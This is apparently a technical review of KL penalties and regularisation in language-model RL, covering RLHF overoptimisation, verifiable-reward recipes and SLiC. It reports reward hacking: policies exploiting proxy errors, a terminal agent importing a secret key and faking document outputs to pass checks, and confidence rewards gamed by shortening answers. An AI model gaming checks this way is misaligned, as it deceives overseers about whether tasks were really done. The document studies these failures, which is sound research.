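The closed-form optimum suggests a reason. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has the highest proxy score of any policy with the same KL from the reference model. A penalty therefore favours policies that gain the most proxy score for a given KL, even if they do so by exploiting the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues point out that PPO already limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of the KL from the starting model, but they don't know why this indirect limit appeared to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

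This result can be consistent with the poor ratings that Ouyang and colleagues got at β = 0 in the same InstructGPT setting. An unpenalised run can pass the best point on the curve and continue down the other side, so it looks bad if the engineers judge only the final policy. Without a penalty, the KL in Gao and colleagues' runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The length of the run then controls the distance, much as β does. Whichever of the two engineers adjust, they need fresh human judgements to find the peak, because real RLHF has no gold model.

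Gao and colleagues warn that their finding on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They used mostly default PPO settings and tested the penalty with only one policy size and one proxy size. The gold and proxy models had similar architectures, so their errors may be correlated. Because the gold model was synthetic, the experiment also leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

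### Training with almost no penalty

Some early assistants were trained with very weak KL penalties. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 and no entropy bonus. With that coefficient, a policy whose KL divergence from its starting point is 100 nats loses only 0.1 from its reward. The best range for InstructGPT was 10 to 20 times higher, although the two projects may have scaled their rewards differently.

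Bai and colleagues chose the KL coefficient of 0.001 after searching over several settings, and other parts of their recipe also restrained the policy. They clipped PPO updates at 0.2 and used a learning rate one hundredth of the pretraining rate. They also collected fresh human feedback at intervals and trained new reward models on it, which reduces overoptimisation in a different way. Their work shows that a recipe can succeed with a very weak KL penalty, but not what took the penalty's place.

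In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) removed the penalty in a controlled comparison. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a small correction to some of them. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. They used rank-8 matrices in the attention layers only, training about 0.2% of the parameters.

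Their reward model came from AlpacaFarm, a public platform for RLHF research, and had learned from 10,000 human comparisons. After 100 steps of PPO, a panel of language models compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. With β at 0.02 and three runs for each version, the win rates were as follows:

| Penalty subtracted from the reward | Win rate (%) |
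|---|---|
| Log-ratio (k1) | 46.7 |
| Log-ratio, with negative values set to zero | 47.5 |
| Half the squared log-ratio (k2) | 47.1 |
| k3 | 49.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 49.8 |
| None | 48.2 |

PPO raised the win rate above the supervised model's 37.0% in every version, and removing the standard penalty did not lower it. By step 180, the KL from the reference model was six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one, but the unpenalised policy's win rate stayed between 47% and 49%.

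The strong result for k3 fits this pattern better than it first appears to. Sun and colleagues found that the KL grew faster with k3 than with the standard penalty, much as it did with no penalty at all. They had put k3 in the reward, where the average gradient of the penalty for a single token is

∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

When the policy is close to the reference model, the two directions of KL are almost equal, so the restraint nearly cancels out. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two, also penalizes large changes only weakly. In the form that Sun and colleagues used, it can't exceed 0.35 for any token. The highest win rates in the table therefore came from weak penalties or none.

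The policy's distance from the reference model still mattered. Across all of Sun and colleagues' runs, the win rate was highest when that distance was between 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, and it fell gradually beyond that. They also trained some policies with a bonus for KL instead of a penalty, and at large distances the reward itself stopped rising or began to fall. They recommend stopping training early, which also saves computing time.

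Their explanation for the unpenalised runs is that LoRA acts as a restraint of its own, since it leaves most of the model untouched. They could not test this, because training all the parameters needed eight processors and they had two. A test of factual accuracy gives some indirect support. They asked several models for short biographies and measured the share of claims that were correct:

| Model | Correct claims (%) | Tokens per response |
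|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 39.7 | 121 |
| LoRA with KL penalty | 39.4 | 171 |
| LoRA without penalty | 38.4 | 218 |
| All parameters trained, with KL penalty | 34.5 | 248 |

AlpacaFarm's released model, trained with a penalty and with all parameters trainable, lost more accuracy than the LoRA model did without a penalty, even though its PPO run was shorter. This suggests that restricting the trainable parameters protected accuracy more than the penalty did. However, the two training runs were developed separately, and the biographies differ in length. The unpenalised LoRA model also wrote longer answers than the penalised one, and win rates rose with length for much of training, so some of its advantage may reflect the judges' preference for longer text.

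Researchers still train with the penalty and compare settings for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical of RLHF with a learned reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares PPO with an algorithm that builds the KL term into its estimates of each token's value, over a range of penalty coefficients. It plots reward against KL, which shows how efficiently each algorithm raises the proxy reward but can't reveal overoptimisation, because the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls. The paper also uses a language model to compare completions, which is more informative about overoptimisation.

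### When a small KL is no protection

The assumption in all these experiments is that a small KL is reasonably safe, because the policy then behaves much like the supervised model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof concerns how often the reference model produces responses with extremely high scores.

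We can write the proxy reward as the true quality of a response plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Formally, e^(st) P(error > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every s > 0. Distributions whose tails follow a power law, such as 1/t³, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

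Suppose that rewards under the reference model average about zero and exceed any large value t with probability 1/t³. The responses above t then have an average reward of 1.5t. Now take a policy that raises the total probability of those responses to 10/t, and leaves the relative probabilities of the other responses unchanged:

| t | Reference probability of exceeding t | Policy's probability of exceeding t | Rise in mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
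|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |

The mean reward rises by the same 15 in every row, while the KL shrinks towards zero down the table. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference model 999 times out of 1,000 and produces an exploit the other time. If the high scores are all due to error and true quality has light tails, the average true quality hardly changes. If the probability of an exploit is slightly higher, such as 1/t^0.8, the mean reward grows without limit as t grows, and the KL still goes to zero.

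This works because the KL added by favouring a rare response depends on the logarithm of its rarity. When the probability of a reward above t falls as 1/t³, that logarithm grows as 3 log t, far more slowly than the reward. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm would grow as t²/2, and the first row of the table would require a KL of about 500 nats. A KL of 0.02 nats could then raise the mean reward by at most 0.2.

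When the reward is heavy-tailed, the penalised objective has no finite maximum, however large β is. This is because the normalising constant Z(x) in the formula for the optimum is the reference model's average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for every β.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. A response that the reference model writes once in a trillion times will almost never appear in PPO's samples, so training can't reinforce it directly. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL will more likely both grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about methods that hold the KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. Once the KL can't grow, a policy can still raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme, possibly by lowering quality elsewhere.

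### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for Llama's text and the Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but text written by a language model is a better guide to RLHF than random tokens are.

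Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, so Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. By their test, current reward models looked light-tailed. However, they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and the scores are only indirect evidence about the reward models' errors.

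Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have light tails and are *independent* of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy better and better. Gao and colleagues' formula for random noise points the same way. If the gold score and the noise are independent and normal, each extra point of proxy score brings an average gain in gold score of

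Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

This is always positive, so random noise can slow the improvement but can't reverse it. In their experiments, though, the gold score fell, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality.

A reward model might, for example, score excellent and terrible responses exactly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to mediocre responses with large positive errors. Stricter selection on the score would stop improving quality, even though the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest a more familiar mechanism, in which longer answers were better throughout the training data and the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short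 ones.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF works with imperfect rewards. Capping the reward would rule out the catastrophic case, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would receive the same reward for a large gain and an enormous one if both exceeded the cap.

### Limiting distance without correcting the reward

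The penalty works in the same way when the reward is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues saw this by accident when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the penalty pulling the policy towards natural language. They had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write such text after any opening, however innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not make it acceptable. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

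Their summarisation models failed more subtly, even though the penalty worked as intended during training. These models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred the results to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, the error was in the human judgements, and fitting them better would not have removed it. The penalty did little to discourage copying, since copied sentences are fluent and the original model already copied some of the time.

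Correcting the reward takes better labels, a better reward model or new data from the places the policy has reached. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the value of new data. Suppose that a team trains in k rounds of equal distance and trains a new reward model for each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up, the gold score becomes

R(d) = d (a − b log d + b log k)

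With k rounds of reward model retraining, the predicted peak in quality is k times as high and k times as far from the original supervised model. Four rounds would let the policy move four times the distance, or sixteen times the KL, before its quality began to fall. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short. If it holds for four rounds, a KL penalty measured from the original supervised model would be sixteen times as large at the new peak, even though retraining had made the reward reliable at that distance.

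## Why do many recent reinforcement-learning recipes drop the penalty?

Some tasks don't need a learned reward model because a program can check the result. It can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run generated code against tests, or inspect a computer after a model has worked on it through a terminal. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is now the standard way to train models to reason, and many of its recipes set β to zero.

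### Rewards checked by a program

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the penalty in RLHF guards against exploitation of the reward model's errors. A program that checks answers leaves less to exploit because it gives every correct response the same reward, so a policy that is always right cannot gain more. The reward also has an upper limit, which rules out the heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues describe.

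A program can still be wrong about what counts as success. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 14,601 terminal tasks for training agents, each with its own checking program. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review the tasks, and it judged that 76.4% had checks too weak to enforce a correct solution, another 10.9% leaked the answer, and only 7.7% had no problem. They then had the same model repair the flawed tasks and discarded those it could not fix, which left 13,565. A model with 9 billion parameters solved 49.4% of a test set called Terminal-Bench Lite before training on any of these tasks, 59.8% after training on the unrepaired set, and 65.6% after training on the repaired set instead.

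The trained agent still cheated sometimes after the repair. In one test, it had to recover a secret key by analysing a cipher, but it imported the key from the cipher's code instead. In another, it deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created empty replacements and typed in the expected results. Both attempts scored zero because the tests' checks were strong enough to detect the cheating. A KL penalty cannot distinguish such solutions from honest ones, so telling them apart requires better checks.

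### What current recipes do

In his 2026 lecture, Lambert says that developers are dropping the penalty from recipes for training agents. He says the developers of the open model GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. But open-instruct still applies a penalty by default, and Zhang and Ba used one on mathematics problems.

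Ivison and colleagues built their recipe on open-instruct but set the KL coefficient β to zero. Lambert, who worked on the project, says in a lecture that a small penalty made the collapse in training less severe but also lowered the reward. He doesn't give the size of either effect, so it is hard to tell how close the decision was.

Other parts of the recipe also dealt with collapse. Runs often failed after about 300 steps, and Ivison and colleagues made them more stable by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling 32 attempts per task instead of 8, and making the test environments more reliable. Reducing noise from the environments could be enough to let a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps train smoothly to 1,000. They also saved the model every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite, so they could go back to an earlier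 version if a run collapsed late. The KL penalty acted much like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and early stopping is easier when a program checks the answers, because finding the best point doesn't require new human judgements.

The unpenalised model also improved on tasks outside its training set. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 72.2% to 93.3% when it could use a terminal, and its score on a benchmark of real software bugs rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. Like the training tasks, these tasks have checkable answers, so the results don't show whether the model kept other abilities, such as writing well.

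### Limits on distance from the sampling policy

Recent recipes still limit how far the policy can move, but they measure the movement from the policy that generated the samples. That policy often differs from the one being trained. An agent may take dozens of turns to finish a task, and waiting for the slowest attempt would leave processors idle, so developers run sampling and training at the same time. *GLM-5* (2026) describes asynchronous algorithms of this kind for long tasks. In Ivison and colleagues' recipe, samples can come from a policy up to four updates old. Even with identical weights, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities.

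These small differences matter more as tasks get longer. Lambert reports that training was stable when the agent took fewer than 5 turns and became increasingly unstable beyond 10. He thinks drift from the sampling policy is now the main cause of failure in agent training, ahead of drift from the starting model.

PPO limits this drift by clipping the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* also tested a KL penalty measured from the latest policy, which did worse than clipping. But for rare tokens, the ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 3 and PPO clips it, although the policy has hardly changed. A fall from 0.90 to 0.75 is a much larger change, but the ratio is 0.83, which is within PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

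Ivison and colleagues use a newer algorithm, DPPO, which uses the difference between the two probabilities instead. It excludes a token from the update when the difference exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.1. DPPO therefore keeps the rare token, whose probability has moved by 0.0002, and excludes the common one, whose probability has moved by 0.15. Lambert says that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi also exclude tokens whose probabilities have moved too far, each with a rule of their own.

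Like PPO's clipping, these rules don't limit how far the policy can move from the supervised model. With a threshold of 0.1, a token's probability could climb from almost 0 to almost 1 over ten successive sampling policies without the token ever being excluded.

### Why the policy may stay close anyway

Online sampling may itself keep a policy near its starting point. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same new tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding.

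Models trained by reinforcement learning improved at the new task and lost almost no performance elsewhere. Models that reached similar accuracy through supervised fine-tuning forgot much more, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop on the other benchmarks.

To find out what determined the forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues designed an experiment small enough to run to completion many times. They trained a simple network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many policies could get a perfect score. They measured forgetting by the loss of accuracy on clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the new task, explained nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method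 they used. Measures of how much the weights had changed explained far less (R² of at most 0.58).

The R² of 0.96 is often quoted on its own, but it comes from this small image task and is for KL(reference ‖ policy), the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. The RLHF direction did almost as well on the same task, at 0.93. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still a strong relationship.

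Shenfeld and colleagues explain the closeness with a result about filtering. Suppose that a model solves a problem correctly by method A 15% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. If we sample from it and keep only the correct solutions, we get A 60% of the time and B 40%. Of all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL from the original:

KL = log(1/0.25) = 1.39 nats

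A policy that always used method B would be just as accurate, but its KL would be log(1/0.10) = 2.30 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions that all use method B moves the model towards that more distant policy. Reinforcement learning reweights what the model already produces, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. One of these conditions is that the set of possible policies is convex, which is generally not true for a neural network, so the proof makes the experimental result plausible for language models but doesn't guarantee it.

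Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the result: it trains on the model's own samples, and it also learns from bad ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the science questions:

| Method | Source of responses | Learns from incorrect responses? | Drift from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes | Small |
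| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No | Small |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Fixed, external | No | Large |
| SimPO | Fixed, external | Yes | Large |

Some research concludes that reinforcement learning drifts less because it trains on the policy's own samples, not because it learns from incorrect responses. Likelihood calibration usually trains on fixed samples, so it may not share this advantage. SimPO, which has no reference model, is closely related to the calibration methods because it trains the model to give correct responses higher probability than incorrect ones. The success of unpenalised reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that a calibration method can do without a constraint.

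The comparison doesn't settle the matter, though, because SimPO's responses were both fixed and external. Its incorrect responses came from another model, and its correct ones from the supervised training data. In one version of SLiC-HF, the responses are fixed but come from the supervised model itself. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test that combination, but two of their other results suggest that the source of the responses could make a large difference. In the image task, they worked out which perfectly accurate policy was closest to the starting model and used it to label the training data. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as the reinforcement learning had. Fixed data can thus keep a model close to its starting point if the responses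 are close to what the model would have produced.

Shenfeld and colleagues also didn't study online training on samples from slightly older policies, which is how asynchronous recipes work. Their results still make it plausible that such recipes stay close to the starting model without a penalty.

### When the reward is the model's own confidence

Staying as close as possible to the reference policy while maximising the reward helps only if the reward is right. In the earlier example with three summaries, the closest policy that always gets the top score writes only the exploit.

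*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that are much easier to exploit than program checks. These rewards are intrinsic, meaning they come from the model itself, and they are higher when the model is more confident in its output. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write code, with and without such rewards. When the reward came from running tests, GRPO without a KL penalty remained stable, and accuracy reached 15.4% after 100 steps. With confidence rewards and no penalty, accuracy rose at first and then stalled or fell. By step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer, because the model could become more confident by writing less.

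They then compared longer unpenalised runs with runs at β = 0.005. The four rewards measure confidence in different ways:

| Reward | Final accuracy, no penalty (%) | Final accuracy, β = 0.005 (%) | Final length, no penalty (tokens) | Final length, β = 0.005 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3 | 13.0 | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9 | 12.7 | about 8,100 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9 | 14.2 | about 8,000 | 1,170 |
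| Probability disparity | 13.3 | 14.1 | about 8,180 | 1,170 |

The penalty appears to have helped with three of the four rewards, but the largest gain, for self-certainty, is hard to interpret because the penalised result is from step 80 and the unpenalised one is from step 200, when the policy had had much longer to deteriorate. In the other three rows, unpenalised policies failed by filling almost the whole limit of 8,192 tokens, and with the penalty they failed by writing very short answers instead. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty delays collapse but does not prevent it, and they found much the same with a 7-billion-parameter model.

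Confidence can sometimes work as a reward. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.5% on the main coding benchmark when trained on self-certainty without a penalty, compared with 34.6% when trained on rewards from tests. Jin and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can learn from its own confidence without collapsing as badly, though their 7-billion-parameter model, from an older family, did collapse.

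### When the penalty cannot bring the policy back

The KL penalty can also fail when the reward is accurate. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed a reward rule meant to reduce false answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and declining to answer earns 0. The best policy answers only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 82% when λ is 4.5.

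Let p be the probability that the policy answers, v the corresponding logit, v₀ its starting value and m the average score from answering. The gradient of the penalised objective with respect to v is

p(1 − p) [ m − β(v − v₀) ]

The first part is the push from the reward, and the second is the KL penalty's pull back towards the starting model. Both are multiplied by p(1 − p), which goes to zero as the policy stops answering, so the pull fades when it is most needed.

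Questions share the model's parameters, so when answering loses points on average, learning to decline hard questions also makes the policy decline easy ones. If each question had its own logit instead, the policy would still learn to answer the questions it is good at. Che and colleagues saw the policy decline easy questions in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which within ten updates had stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their proof doesn't cover ordinary language models, in which answers and refusals share parameters, so the evidence for those is experimental.

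A KL penalty in the other direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), wouldn't fade in this way. Its pull on v is β(p₀ − p), where p₀ is the starting probability of answering, about 88% in Che and colleagues' simulations. Once p has fallen to 0.0001, the usual penalty's pull is only 0.001β, compared with 0.88β for the other direction. For a question that the model gets right half the time, with λ at 4.5 and β at 0.05, the usual penalty would balance the reward only when the policy answered about 5 times in a quadrillion. The other direction would keep the probability at about 2.5%, so the policy would still produce some answers to learn from during training.

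This second penalty would be difficult to estimate from the policy's own samples, because almost all of them would be refusals. Cross-entropy on responses sampled from the reference model has the same gradient as the penalty and avoids this problem, because those responses still include plenty of answers.

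## What do SLiC and SLiC-HF use in place of the penalty?

SLiC uses a cross-entropy or KL regularisation term, and SLiC-HF uses cross-entropy. Both methods apply the term to a fixed target text, whereas RLHF applies its penalty to the text the policy generates, so even SLiC's KL term restrains the model differently. The SLiC paper also tests calibration without a regularisation term.

### How SLiC works

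Before calibration, Zhao and colleagues used beam search to generate candidate outputs from the supervised model, usually 15 for each input in its training set.

Next they ranked each input's candidates by similarity to the human-written target. ROUGE was the obvious measure, but they planned to report ROUGE scores and didn't want to train on the same metric. They used the model's internal representations instead. The model produces a vector for each token of a text, and Zhao and colleagues compared spans of n tokens by the similarity of their vectors. Precision, P_n, is how closely the candidate's spans match their nearest counterparts in the target, on average. Recall, R_n, is the same thing in the other direction. The score is

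s = Σ_n 2 P_n R_n / (P_n + R_n), for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8

A candidate that adds material missing from the target loses precision, and one that leaves material out loses recall.

Finally, they drew pairs of candidates and trained the policy to minimise

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_better|x) + log π(y_worse|x)) + λ L_reg

Suppose δ is 10, as in their final models, and the better candidate has a log-probability of −20 and the worse one −18. The ranking loss is then 12. It reaches zero when the better candidate's log-probability is 10 higher than the worse one's, which makes the better candidate about 22,000 times as probable. Zhao and colleagues also tried three more elaborate losses, including BRIO's, but the ranking loss gave the largest improvement.

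The ranking loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* that related losses do not constrain absolute probabilities, so a preferred response can become less probable even as the gap between it and the rejected response grows. L_reg constrains the absolute probability of the target text, but not those of the candidates.

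### Cross-entropy and KL along the target

Let y stand for the target text and y_<t for the part of it before position t. The two versions of the regularisation term are

L_CE = −Σ_t log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

L_KL = Σ_t Σ_v π(v | x, y_<t) log[ π(v | x, y_<t) / π_ref(v | x, y_<t) ]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Cross-entropy is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, so including it means continuing that training alongside calibration. The KL version compares the policy's whole next-token distribution with the supervised model's at each position in the target.

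Zhao and colleagues describe both as ways to stop a model from "deviating significantly from their fine-tuned MLE objective", where MLE (maximum likelihood estimation) is ordinary supervised training. That describes cross-entropy better than KL, because cross-entropy favours the training text even when this takes the policy away from the supervised model. Take a position in the target where only three tokens are possible:

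| | Target token | Second token | Third token | Cross-entropy | KL from supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Policy 2 | 0.90 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Policy 1 has swapped the probabilities of the two non-target tokens. This leaves cross-entropy unchanged, because it depends only on the target token's probability. Policy 2 has given the target a higher probability. It has moved about as far as Policy 1, but its cross-entropy has improved, so training with the cross-entropy term would encourage the move.

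The two terms also differ in strength. At the start of calibration, the KL term has no effect because the policy and the supervised model are identical, while cross-entropy already pushes up the target token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.40 in the example. If calibration then reduced the target token's probability to 0.01 and the other two tokens kept their relative shares, the cross-entropy push would rise to 0.99, but the KL push would be only 0.05. The KL push is weak because its gradient is multiplied by the token's current probability, which is also why the RLHF penalty failed to restore Che and colleagues' policy after it had stopped answering questions. With equal weights, cross-entropy therefore protects the target text against collapse much more strongly, while KL better protects the alternatives at each position.

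Once every pair has reached its margin, the ranking loss has no gradient and only the regularisation term still acts. A KL term pulls the policy back towards the supervised model until some pairs fall below their margins again. A cross-entropy term keeps fitting the policy to the human-written targets, which can lead to overfitting because Zhao and colleagues had already picked the supervised checkpoint that did best on validation data.

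### An error in the printed formula

The KL formula in the SLiC paper has no sum over the vocabulary. At each position it contains only the target token's contribution, p log(p/q), where p is the token's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the supervised model. This can't be the intended loss. Its derivative with respect to p is

log(p/q) + 1

which is zero at p = q/e. At that point the term equals −q/e, although a KL divergence is never negative.

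Implementing the formula literally would therefore push each target token's probability down to about 37% of its original value, or from 0.60 to 0.22 in the example above. Over a target of 20 tokens, the human-written text would become about 485 million times less probable. The accompanying description, that the term minimises the distance between the two models' distributions at each token, makes sense only if the formula includes the sum.

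RLHF code can leave out the sum because the policy generates the tokens, and one of the two calculations in Lambert's example code does this. The same shortcut doesn't work in SLiC because a target token isn't a sample from the policy.

### Drift that the target text doesn't reveal

Even with the sum restored, SLiC's KL term measures something narrower than the RLHF penalty does. Both take the divergence from policy to reference at each token, but RLHF compares the two models after text that the policy wrote, while SLiC compares them after text that a person wrote.

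Suppose that a supervised model opens its summary of a post with "I" half the time and with "My" half the time, and that the human-written target begins with "I". After "My", the model writes an accurate summary 99% of the time and a misleading one 1% of the time. Calibration then reverses these two figures and changes nothing else. SLiC's KL term is still zero, because both models give the same probabilities to the first word and to every word along the target. Cross-entropy on the target hasn't changed either. The RLHF penalty would measure

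0.5 × (0.99 log 99 − 0.01 log 99) = 2.25 nats

If the policy had started to prefer "My" to "I", SLiC's KL term would have reflected the change, because the term covers the whole vocabulary at the first position. However, it doesn't cover anything the policy writes after departing from the target.

The example exaggerates how independent the two openings are. The model's behaviour after each depends on the same parameters, so a term that preserves its behaviour after "I" probably also preserves some of its behaviour after "My". Measuring how much would require sampling from the calibrated policy and computing the log-ratio, which Zhao and colleagues didn't report for SLiC or SLiC-HF.

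### What happened when the term was removed

The SLiC paper tested whether the regularisation term was needed. It compared calibration with cross-entropy, with KL and with neither, using a 500-million-parameter version of Google's summarisation model PEGASUS and keeping the learning rate and margin the same. The tests used four sets of texts with human-written summaries: CNN and Daily Mail articles, BBC articles (XSUM), Reddit stories (RedditTIFU) and chat dialogues (SAMSum). The score for each set was the geometric mean of three versions of ROUGE.

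The last row of this table is the average improvement over the supervised model that Zhao and colleagues report. The other rows are calculated from their ROUGE scores for each dataset.

| Improvement (%) | No regularisation | Cross-entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| XSUM | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| RedditTIFU | 10.2 | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| SAMSum | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Average score | 3.48 | 4.06 | 4.09 |

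The average score was 32.2 for the supervised model, 33.3 after calibration without regularisation, and 33.5 with either regularisation term. The SLiC paper concludes that about 85% of the gain remains without regularisation (a 3.48% improvement compared with 4.09%). On this evidence, regularisation helps a little, but calibration still improves the model without it.

The RedditTIFU results need caution, however. The unregularised model and the KL model have identical scores on all three versions of ROUGE (30.73, 9.68 and 24.05). Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to match to two decimal places on all three, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other. The reported averages include these scores. Without RedditTIFU, the average improvements are about 2.4% with no regularisation, 3.3% with cross-entropy and 3.1% with KL, and the share of the gain that remains without regularisation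 falls from 85% to roughly three-quarters.

These differences are also small compared with the effects of other choices. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the cross-entropy model, its result on RedditTIFU improved and its average gain rose from 4.06% to 4.27%. This change is seven times the gap between cross-entropy and KL, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They also started calibration from two supervised checkpoints, one with the best ROUGE and one with the lowest perplexity. The gains were 3.96% and 4.93%, a bigger difference than between using a regularisation term and using none.

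ROUGE on validation data is also an indirect measure of drift, because a policy could move far from the supervised model and still overlap just as much with human-written summaries. Zhao and colleagues have better evidence that calibrated text doesn't degenerate. On RedditTIFU, the share of summaries containing consecutive repeated phrases was 0.90% for the supervised model with its usual length correction, 0.12% for the calibrated model with the same correction and 0.03% for the calibrated model without it. Widening the beam from 1 to 20 lowered the supervised model's ROUGE-1 from 27.78 to 24.10, while the calibrated model's stayed at 30.0. However, all of these calibrated models used cross-entropy regularisation, as did those in a study of model sizes from 50 million to 2 billion parameters. The unregularised model appears only in the comparison above.

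SLiC also has a restraint that calibration on human preferences lacks. It favours candidates that resemble the human-written target, which the supervised model was trained to produce, so the ranking loss itself pulls the policy towards the training text. The similarity score also penalises extra material, so making a summary longer isn't an easy way to raise its score. A ranking based on human preferences can reward text quite unlike the supervised model's, so the 85% figure may be too optimistic there.

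In BRIO, Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on their ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, whereas SLiC's unregularised model still could. Both used much the same kind of objective, ranking outputs by similarity to the target. The two projects differed in their base models, margins and treatment of length, and neither tested which difference was responsible. Together, the results suggest that whether a ranking loss is safe by itself depends on the settings.

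Zhao and colleagues kept the regularisation in their final recipe. For their 2-billion-parameter models they chose KL, with δ fixed at 10 and the product of λ and the learning rate fixed at 10⁻⁵. Each training step changes the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient of L, so fixing this product keeps the regularisation part of the step constant, and lowering the learning rate weakens only the calibration part. The best learning rate was 10⁻⁵ on five of their eight tasks, which makes λ equal to 1. On two others, including SAMSum, it was 10⁻⁶, which makes λ equal to 10. These two tasks therefore worked best with regularisation ten times as strong, relative to the calibration loss, as on the other five.

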